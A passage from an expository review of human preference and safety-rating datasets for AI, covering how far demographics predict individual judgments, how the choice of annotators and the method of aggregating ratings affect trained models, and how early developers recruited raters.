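Quotas, cluster centers and rules for finding dissent are worth using only if people's judgments of AI differ in ways a developer can foresee. Four large collections of ratings give some idea of how much people differ and whether age, ethnicity, politics or country predicts the differences. Averages vary between groups, sometimes by a lot, but a person's traits are a poor guide to how that person will judge a given answer.

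### Four collections of ratings

PRISM is the most international of the four. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific, an online panel. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models and scored the answers. The sample included groups of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

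HUMAINE, the project behind *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had far more participants but covered only Britain and the United States. It was run by employees of Prolific, a company with an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English.

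Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety judgments instead of preferences in *DICES Dataset*. The tests of annotator selection described earlier mostly used their set of 990 conversations. Their smaller set of 350 is better for comparing groups, because every rater judged every conversation.

| Dataset | People | Source | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific, 75 countries | Up to four answers to their own opening message, each scored from 1 to 100 |
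| HUMAINE | 23,404 | Prolific, Britain and US | Two of 28 models, after talking to both |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Labeling platform, five countries | Four answers at a time, designed to differ |
| DICES-350 | 123, of whom 104 kept | Paid contractors, US | Whether a chatbot's last reply was safe |

In PRISM and HUMAINE, people chose their own topics, which makes group differences harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people talked about gender more often than men did, and that older people talked more about elections and travel. If older people prefer a certain model, they may have different tastes, or the model may be good at travel advice. DICES avoids this problem, as does the part of Community Alignment in which at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

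### Which panel chooses, and who is satisfied

In PRISM's third case study, Kirk and colleagues examine who benefits when a particular set of people decides. They say the ideal experiment would be to train a separate model on each group's ratings and then see how much other people liked it. They used a cheaper substitute, in which a panel picks its favorite from the 21 existing models and everyone else has to use that model.

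The researchers drew seven kinds of panel. Four had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched American sample. The other three had 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over. Each panel chose the model with the highest average score among its members. The researchers then checked how satisfied four sets of Americans had been with that model: the full sample, everyone who wasn't male, everyone who wasn't white, and everyone under 45. They measured satisfaction by the model's average score and by how often people rated its opening answer above the others they saw.

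Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less, as one would expect from chance. Each participant had seen only some of the models, so about six people in a panel of ten had rated any given model. If people's scores for a model have a standard deviation of 25 points and one model is truly 5 points better than another, a panel of ten would put the worse model ahead about 36% of the time, and a panel of 100 about 13% of the time.

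The make-up of the panel also mattered. Panels of 100 men chose worse for the full sample than mixed panels of 100, and people left out of a panel tended to be worse off. The choices of all-white panels appeared to suit the full sample better than those of mixed panels of the same size, but they left non-white people worse off. A plausible reason is that white people made up most of the sample, so an all-white panel reflected the majority's preferences with less noise. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel.

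No panel could have chosen a model that everyone preferred. Even the best model for the American sample came first only 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others, where about 25% would be expected by chance.

The results were similar for the British sample and after the researchers filled in missing ratings with estimates. But the researchers drew the panels from the same 300 or so people who served as the population, so the experiment doesn't show how well a panel would choose for people outside that group. Kirk and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether groups chose different models because their tastes differed or because their conversations did. The data date from November and December 2023, when the models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so which model won is now only of historical interest. The danger of using small panels doesn't depend on which models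 are compared.

PRISM's rankings of models by region need even more caution. Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But PRISM had only about 120 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that 100 people drawn at random from the whole dataset were too few to rank the top ten models reliably. Chance alone could therefore have produced much of the regional difference.

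### Age, ethnicity, politics and language

HUMAINE's larger sample gives a better idea of which traits matter. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers recruited separately for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country, and each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

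A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group.

A shift of 2.8 places is moderate among 28 models, since an unrelated ranking would differ from the overall one by about 9.3 places on average. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Many models in the lower part of the table were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in votes could move one of them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model for the two countries' adults as a whole, and it stayed at or near the top for most groups.

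The statistical model behind these figures adjusts for each trait separately, so it can't detect a preference found only among, say, young Black conservatives. It also pulls each group's results towards the average, which protects against flukes but may hide some real differences.

Preferences can differ by language as well as by ethnicity and age. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models that divided the language groups most, two groups drawn at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular than Opus 4 Thinking in non-English groups, although Opus 4 Thinking was the stronger model overall.

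Those five pairs were the most extreme cases. Language also differs from age because it can affect the quality of the responses people rate. People who write in Polish may want the same things as people who write in English but get worse Polish from one of the models. Whether or not the two groups want the same things, a developer needs Polish-speaking annotators, because English speakers can't judge the Polish.

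### When people judge safety

In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% when people picked an overall winner. Ordinary conversations rarely give people much reason to call one model safer than another. DICES was designed to provide such reasons, using conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful.

Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. These raters called about 60% of conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

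The company's own safety experts were much stricter than the crowd. Their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse was true on only 4%. These experts also help write the safety guidelines, so they may have been applying company policy while the crowd was giving its own opinion.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that Black and white raters judged very differently. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree," and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of Black raters but only 36% of white raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence in America explains the gap.

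That explanation is convincing for this conversation, but a gap of that size isn't strong evidence on its own. If there were no real differences between Black and white raters, about six of the 350 conversations would still show such a gap by chance. More conversations help reveal patterns across topics, but each group's average still depends on the same two dozen people.

Homan and colleagues combined both DICES sets, with 252 raters in all, and found that ethnicity and gender interacted strongly, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A developer who set separate quotas for women and for Asian people could miss this, because both quotas could be filled without any Asian women on the panel. However, combining traits leaves few raters in each group. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, which leaves three or four DICES-350 raters in each.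 The finding that Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to harmful content came from only ten people.

Data cleaning may also have removed some real dissent. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 people, and one warning sign they used was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They checked each suspicious case by hand before removing anyone, which reduces the risk.

### When the answers are all alike

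Even an ideal set of annotators can't reveal a preference if the answers they compare don't differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues use the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, annotators will choose among those, and the developer will learn nothing about the demand for religious ones.

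To find out how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues commissioned a YouGov survey of 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four replies to each. The researchers had picked three of the replies to represent a value, its opposite and a balance between them. Most of the requests concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and concern for security versus self-expression.

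In every country, people's scores varied widely around the balanced position. The 21 models, given the same requests in English, nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range.

Some of that spread among people is probably chance, because each person answered only about seven questions on each contrast. If someone picked at random among the three prepared replies, their score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would often fall well to one side of the middle. The survey is stronger evidence that the models were alike than that people have firm and opposing values.

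How similar the models' replies are has a large effect on what annotators can teach. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, which is roughly what would happen if each reply had a 4% chance of doing so. At that rate, only about 77 of 1,000 comparisons would test a preference for traditional values by pairing a traditional reply with one that wasn't. A group that made up 10% of the annotators would judge about eight of those.

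To get more varied replies, Zhang and colleagues had one model write all four together and told it that they should "represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. The researchers then tested whether models could learn a given value from each kind of data, using PRISM's prompts and an AI judge that always chose the reply that better expressed the value. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, beat their starting versions about as often as chance would predict. Models fine-tuned on the varied replies from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time.

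This is why Community Alignment's annotators saw one ordinary reply and three deliberately varied ones at the start of each conversation. But the experiment used a consistent artificial judge, and real annotators may care less about these values than about clarity or length. Eldagla and colleagues found almost no personal differences that improved predictions in Community Alignment itself. Varied replies make it possible to observe differences in values, but people's choices may not depend on those values.

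### Most of the variation lies within groups

Two groups can have clearly different averages even though most of the disagreement is among members of the same group. Statisticians split the total variance of people's answers into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

The share of variation that group membership explains is the second part divided by the total. For two groups of equal size with an overall approval rate of 50%, this share is the square of the gap between their approval rates. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other approve of an answer, the gap is 0.1 and group membership explains 1% of the variation. A gap of 20 points explains 4%.

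Even the lynching example follows this pattern. Among its 48 Black and white raters, race explains about 11% of the variation in whether people called the reply unsafe, and the rest is variation within each racial group. At the rates Homan and colleagues report, two Black raters would agree 58% of the time, two white raters 54%, and a Black rater and a white rater 44%.

Members of some demographic groups agree with one another only slightly more than with outsiders, or even less. *GRASP* (2023) measures both kinds of agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one world region, people aged 18 to 30 agreed with one another slightly more than with outsiders (0.119 against 0.111). In another region, the same age group agreed with one another less than with outsiders (0.063 against 0.100). Every other age and gender group listed for that second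 region also agreed less internally than with outsiders, so looking for a typical member to speak for any of these groups would make little sense.

Even political views only modestly predict people's answers to many questions. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Americans' political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. When language models simulated the same survey, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation on gender roles and up to 67% on banks. A developer who used simulated annotators to decide which groups to recruit would therefore greatly overestimate how useful demographic quotas are.

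Traits predict people's lasting opinions better than these percentages suggest, because some of the variation within groups comes from people answering inconsistently. If people answered an evenly split question as inconsistently as in the small study of memory mentioned earlier, where they repeated their choice 68% of the time, only about 36% of the variation would be lasting. A trait that explained 4% of all the variation would then explain 11% of the lasting part, which still leaves most of it unexplained.

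### Predicting one person's judgment

A more direct test is whether knowing someone's traits helps a model predict that person's ratings. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested this on toxic comments by adding a layer to a neural network for each demographic group. The added layers did not significantly improve the network's predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups, such as assuming that someone's traits must help predict their ratings because group averages differ.

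In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with an eight-billion-parameter language model. They used 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 Americans judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The safety ratings came from DICES. Some versions of the model received only the text, some also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and others received the rater's identification number.

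When the model had been given other ratings by the same people, adding their traits improved its predictions a little, and adding their identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the numbers alone. When the researchers tested the model on people whose ratings it had never been given, traits made almost no difference.

The small gain from traits came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If a dataset includes only one Asian man in his sixties with a college degree, that description identifies him, and the model can memorize his habits rather than learn from his traits. For combinations that many people shared, traits gave no consistent benefit.

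Orlikowski and colleagues did not include raters' politics or attitudes, which might predict ratings better. They note a contrary result in *When the Majority is Wrong*, where demographic traits improved predictions of individual ratings and raters' identification numbers made them worse. Traits seem to matter most when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when gay people judge homophobic comments.

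In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) split a hate-speech dataset with more than 11,000 annotators into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. Demographic traits helped most when annotators mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. More training data also helped, as did having the same combinations of traits in both sets.

Cai and Zafarani found that annotators' traits improved a model's predictions at most slightly. In the most favorable of the four settings they highlight, traits raised the chance that the model would score a hateful comment above a harmless one from 64.7% to 66.0%. Shuffling the traits among annotators lowered that figure slightly, which suggests that the gain was real. In two of the other settings, traits made no difference. They got better results by relying on the text and letting traits adjust the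 prediction mainly when the text left the model uncertain.

Telling a language model more of a person's traits doesn't necessarily help it predict their ratings. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five models how people with particular traits would rate a text. The models usually did best with one to three traits and worse with all eight. On toxicity, telling one model a person's politics and whether they were LGBTQ raised its agreement with human ratings from 0.276 to 0.323, where 1 would be perfect. On politeness, telling another model the person's race lowered agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because eight traits can be combined in 255 ways and the best of so many combinations will score well partly by chance.

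*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given a person's traits generally did best on survey questions that divided people, while models without that information did best on questions where most people agreed. So developers have the most reason to collect demographic information for divisive questions, and little reason to use it for the rest.

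### What demographic quotas can do

A quota on a trait that explains 1% of the variation makes an estimate only slightly more precise, reducing the number of people needed by about 1%. Quotas are much better at preventing bias. Suppose a group makes up half the population but only 20% of the annotator pool. If this group's average differs from everyone else's by 10 points, the pool's average will be off by 3 points. If the gap is 34 points, it will be off by about 10. A quota or a weight corrects this. This correction matters even when traits predict individuals poorly, because a big sample largely averages out individual differences within a group but doesn't fix the group's underrepresentation.

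A quota that puts two or three people from each minority on a panel may make it look diverse, but their ratings are almost no reliable guide to what those minorities think. If three Black raters had judged the lynching conversation, there would have been a 22% chance that most of them would not have called it unsafe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 34-point gap between two groups on one item, a developer would need about 30 people from each group. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 390 from each.

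The right quotas also depend on what people are rating. HUMAINE suggests starting with age for general chatbot preferences, while the lynching example suggests starting with race for racist content. Homan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which raters' identities and beliefs were more strongly related to how they judged anti-Black posts than to how they judged vulgar ones.

To distinguish between people more finely, a developer should rely on their past ratings. PRISM has a median of 19 comparisons per person, enough for only rough distinctions, while Community Alignment's median of 67 allows better ones. Quotas may still be worth having for fairness or public trust, even where they hardly change the ratings.

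### From ratings to trained models

All four datasets depend on people who signed up for paid online work, so they share the problems of honesty and self-selection described earlier. They also leave out most people who don't use the languages offered. YouGov's samples matched each country on age, gender, education and region, but not on willingness to answer surveys.

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error or poor task design. The same doubt applies to the other three datasets to different degrees. Group differences could also come from how people use a rating scale, a problem that asking them to compare answers avoids. For example, if older people avoid extreme scores, their averages will differ from younger people's even where both groups prefer the same answers.

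Rating datasets record what people thought of existing answers. They don't show how a model would behave after training on one group's judgments instead of another's, and the effect could be larger or smaller than the gap in ratings. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer the first of two answers, and the original model gives both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, with τ, the penalty for drifting from the original model, set at 0.25, a model trained on the first group's choices would give the first answer 69% of the time. A model trained on the second group's choices would give it 31% of the time, so a 10-point gap in ratings would become a 38-point gap in behavior. If the developer instead pooled equal numbers of judgments from both groups, the model would still give each answer half the time, and its behavior would not reflect the difference between the groups.

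## What happens when models are trained on different groups' judgments

Researchers can test how differences in ratings affect a model by training otherwise identical models on different people's judgments and comparing them. Several teams have done this with small models and found that the resulting models differ. In the most detailed experiment, though, the choice of raters affected the models' toxicity less than the method of combining ratings did.

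### The same responses, rated by different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people from the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and some came from datasets designed to provoke harmful replies. A chatbot with no safety filter answered them, sometimes after being told to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. All participants rated responses from the same set of 1,761, so differences between groups couldn't come from their choice of topics, as they could in PRISM.

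Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than white participants did. Of the 70 differences between groups that Ali and colleagues tested, seven had p-values of 0.01 or below, while chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

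The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization. For each pair of groups they compared, they trained one version of every model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1 and marked each response as emotionally aware or not.

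| Groups | Difference in ratings | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men's odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower | Women's version 0.035 less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives' odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher | Liberals' version 0.049 more emotionally aware |
| White and Black participants | Black participants' odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher | White participants' version 0.046 more emotionally aware |

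Differences in odds look bigger than they are. If half of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, but that figure belongs to sensitivity.)

The differences between the models are modest too. A gap of 0.049 means that about five more responses in 100 counted as emotionally aware. But training on everyone's ratings raised the emotional awareness score by only 0.083, so the choice of raters mattered a good deal for this quality. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap of 0.035 between the models.

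In each comparison, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. The reason isn't obvious, because the training method uses only which of two responses has the better rating. If women had rated every response one step more toxic than men did, training on either group's ratings should have produced much the same model. Perhaps the groups ordered some responses differently, or the more generous group gave so many similar ratings that its data contained fewer useful pairs.

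Chance could also explain part of the gaps. They were consistent across the seven models, with p-values of 0.01 or less, but all seven models learned from the same people. The test therefore suggests that an eighth model trained on these ratings would show a similar gap, but not that a model trained on a new sample of people would. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If the survey assigned responses at random, only about a third of the responses they rated would also appear among an equal number of ratings from white participants. The experiment did not train models on two random samples of white participants, which would have shown how much models can differ by chance.

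### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to turn several annotators' judgments of the same item into one label for training. Ali and colleagues used the toxicity ratings to compare majority voting with four alternatives.

| What the models learned from | Number of labels | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
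| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information that majority voting suppresses.

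The result for averaging counts against that conclusion. Averaging hides disagreement as completely as majority voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings. A simpler explanation is that majority voting is unreliable with so few raters. An average of 3.1 people rated each response on a five-point scale. Two raters who disagree always tie, and three raters choosing at random would all pick different points 48% of the time. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so the "majority" label was often one person's rating. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater. Majority voting might do better with 20 raters per response.

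Training only on unanimous responses probably did poorly largely because it left so little data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so this method left about a twentieth as many labels as keeping every rating. The remaining responses were also unusual, because unanimity is more likely when a case is clear or has fewer raters. Training on 260 responses picked at random, with all their ratings, would help separate these causes. But the number of labels can't explain all the differences in the table, because averaging the ratings did much better than using a single rater's judgments, with the same number of labels.

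The rating scale also mattered. When Ali and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to yes or no and dropped neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. That difference of 0.044 is slightly larger than the gap between the women's and men's versions.

Other researchers have improved models by giving some annotators less influence. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability during training and relies less on those who seem unreliable. With 227 annotators, this method raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 36.7 to 41.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a general test in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's. The test can't show whether the method discounted careless annotators or dissenting ones. *RA-DPO* (2026), on detecting sexism, uses agreement among annotators to filter the training pairs. Women and men may disagree about what is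 sexist, so this filter could remove judgments that a developer would want to examine.

### Less toxic according to whom?

Ali and colleagues treat a larger fall in toxicity as a better result, although their participants disagreed about which responses were toxic. They measured toxicity with GPT-4o-mini, so the version trained on women's ratings may have done better partly because GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to women's. The researchers would have to ask women and men to rate both versions to find out whether each group got the model it wanted.

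Two human experts checked 50 of the AI judge's verdicts and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. With so few responses, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 75% and 95%. Random errors would tend to shrink the gaps rather than create them. For example, if the judge misclassified 15% of responses in each direction, a true gap of 7 points in emotional awareness would appear as 4.9. It would be more serious if the judge consistently preferred one group's taste, and a check by two experts can't rule that out.

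AI judges can agree more with one pool of annotators than with another. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), three AI judges each agreed with the majority of crowd workers more often than with the majority of experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The experts were a weak standard, since two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Experts and crowd workers ranked the few AI models in the study in the same order. But reward models learn from labels on individual items, so the matching rankings are weak evidence that a developer could train on either group's labels with the same result.

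Members of the same group in Ali and colleagues' experiment did not share a single view either. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when everyone agrees. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the six groups, so the version trained on women's ratings learned from women who often disagreed.

Women and men also seem especially likely to differ on questions about gender, so the gap might be smaller for cooking or tax advice. All seven models were "uncensored" versions with few safeguards, so they had more toxicity to remove than a commercial assistant would.

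### A panel of 145 against a pool of 1,394

A developer might use a representative panel instead of separating people into groups. Sana and colleagues tested this by training Llama models on PRISM. They trained one version on all 1,394 raters, another on the 145-person panel they had drawn to match American demographics, and a third on PRISM's own representative sample of 230 Americans. For a fourth, they used all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being selected for the 145-person panel. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write and vote on.

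Among eight-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the panel's judgments beat the one trained on the full pool's in 61.8% of comparisons, despite training on 5,737 judgments instead of 57,750. The weighted version beat the full pool's in only 52.0%. That small gain has two possible causes, because the weighting also corrected for how many judgments each rater supplied.

Representativeness does not seem to explain the panel's success, because the weighted version had the same training objective on average and ten times as much data but did not do as well. The panel also beat PRISM's sample of Americans 57.6% of the time on principles written by Americans, although only 56 of the panel's 145 members were recruited in the United States.

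The less data a model was trained on, the higher it ranked. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so training went through the panel's judgments about 20 times but the full pool's only twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model for fewer steps, until training had changed it about as much as the others, and it still ranked first. But this shorter training still went through the panel's judgments about 12 times, so repetition could still explain the result. They also trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. A model trained on the judgments of 145 randomly chosen raters would have been a good test of both explanations, but they didn't include one.

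### Separate countries and mixed pools

The differences between groups can also shrink during training. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They started from the survey answers of 100 people per country, chosen to match the national population on sex, age and education. Language models turned those answers into requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

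The researchers tested the models on 900 dilemmas and compared their answers with country profiles from a different survey. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. In a separate test, people from India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's reply over the original model's as more typical of their country's values 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. Real survey answers seem to have helped, because survey-based data reduced the error for India by 18.1%, while the same amount of data built from invented personas reduced it by only 7.0%.

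However, the trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, so some of the improvement may have come from a change that all five models shared. Supervised fine-tuning, another training method, kept 30%, so the loss depends partly on the method. This experiment is a reason not to assume that a small gap in ratings will become a large gap in behavior, though in theory it can.

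When a developer pools judgments from people who disagree, training can move the model further from the minority's preferences. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked how strongly a model favored the answers that each side preferred. The model favored the minority's answers less to begin with, and the gap grew during direct preference optimization on the pooled data as its preference for the majority's answers strengthened.

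A larger pool of annotators can also make a reward model worse. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports a test on simulated control tasks that raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Several reward models performed worse as the judgments became more varied, but the performance of one with several specialized components hardly changed. Barreto and colleagues' case for collecting each judgment from a new person may therefore depend on using a model that can represent differences between people.

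Training separate models is one way to represent those differences. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) asked people how a content moderation system should treat pairs of sentences, then trained models on different demographic groups' answers. The models' accuracy on a common test set differed by group. Letting the models vote improved accuracy for some combinations of traits, though minority groups can still be outvoted.

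### The missing comparison

Sana and colleagues tested a representative panel, the dual active learning experiments tested informative annotators, and van der Meer and colleagues tested dissenting ones. These experiments used different data and measures of success, so their results can't be used to rank the three aims. None of the experiments described here compares all three on the same budget, and no other published experiment appears to have done so by retraining a language model or reward model.

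Research on reducing annotation costs often doesn't address which people to ask. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares ways of choosing which answers to show annotators, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* leaves methods for several annotators to future work.

A fair comparison of selection rules would need many people's judgments of the same answers, so that researchers could apply each rule to the same records. PRISM lacks such data, but the part of Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset with at least ten people per prompt would be a good starting point. Researchers would have to draw several panels under each rule, along with random panels of the same size, and train every model on the same number of judgments for the same number of steps. People from each group who had not supplied training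 data could then judge the models' answers.

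## Whom AI developers have asked

Developers have been choosing annotators for years without such a comparison. Their early papers show that they mostly chose people who were available through freelance websites, wrote well and agreed with the researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI later asked members of the public what rules an AI system should follow.

### Forty contractors and a few dozen crowd workers

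Ouyang and colleagues found InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates had to flag toxic, political or otherwise sensitive text, rank answers by quality, write replies to sensitive requests, and say for which groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers did the flagging and ranking themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, but they treated this as a soft cutoff and made the final choice subjectively. They asked about groups as a partial substitute for demographic quotas, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic traits.

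Only 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each (about four people each), and Americans made up 17% (about three people).

Researchers and customers also influenced the data. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They told annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

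Bai and colleagues invited experienced American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, looked at the roughly 20 most prolific, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They did not screen workers by agreement, and they assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

Anthropic eventually had about 30 "select" workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they earned money per task while the Upwork workers earned an hourly wage. The average Mechanical Turk worker therefore had four to six times as much influence as the average Upwork worker.

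Bai and colleagues also had workers review one another's choices. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so filtering on agreement would have penalized them for asking hard questions. Selecting good writers can also exclude people who write plain or clumsy English but are excellent judges of medical advice.

### How screening produces agreement

Testing annotators against the researchers' own answers suits Coyne's extension role. But when a developer wants to know what a population thinks, such testing can exclude the people who most need to be heard.

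Suppose the researchers approve of the disputed kind of answer in the invented population, and an applicant must match their choices on at least 15 of 20 comparisons. Ten comparisons involve the disputed kind of answer, and the other ten are ordinary ones on which everyone matches the researchers 85% of the time. About 97% of cluster A would pass, 31% of B, and almost nobody from C. If B's members are each undecided, approval among the people hired would be about 87% instead of 74%. If only two of the 20 comparisons involved the disputed kind of answer, 75% of C would pass. The size of the distortion therefore depends on how much of the test involves disputed answers, and OpenAI's test concentrated on sensitive material, where values are most likely to differ.

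OpenAI has some evidence that its screening did little harm. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same companies, without giving them the screening test, only to evaluate the finished models. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did. But the comparison was easy. The screened contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, and even people with very different values could agree that following instructions is better than ignoring them.

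The unscreened people also agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened people did (77% versus 73% of the time). Selecting people who agreed with the researchers evidently didn't make the group unusually uniform, though the two groups may have judged material of different difficulty.

Developers can also increase agreement after hiring workers. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, used 70 full-time crowd workers and accepted a batch of judgments only if agreement in the inspected part reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, while the researchers and the annotation company discussed the workers' questions almost daily. Some early disputes were about how an assistant should handle gun control and marijuana legalization.

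Clearer rules probably explain part of the rise, because the researchers concluded that their first criteria had been too simple. But on gun control, the workers may just have learned which answer would get a batch accepted.

### The 18.6% figure

A developer can also filter people after they have answered. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful it would be to answer requests in English.

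Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then measured how consistently each person rated requests within a theme, rather than whether the person answered a repeated question the same way. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. They counted the half of annotators with the lower ratios as consistent.

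The researchers then repeatedly drew five people for each request and took the majority verdict, with 50 out of 100 as the boundary for "harmful". Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

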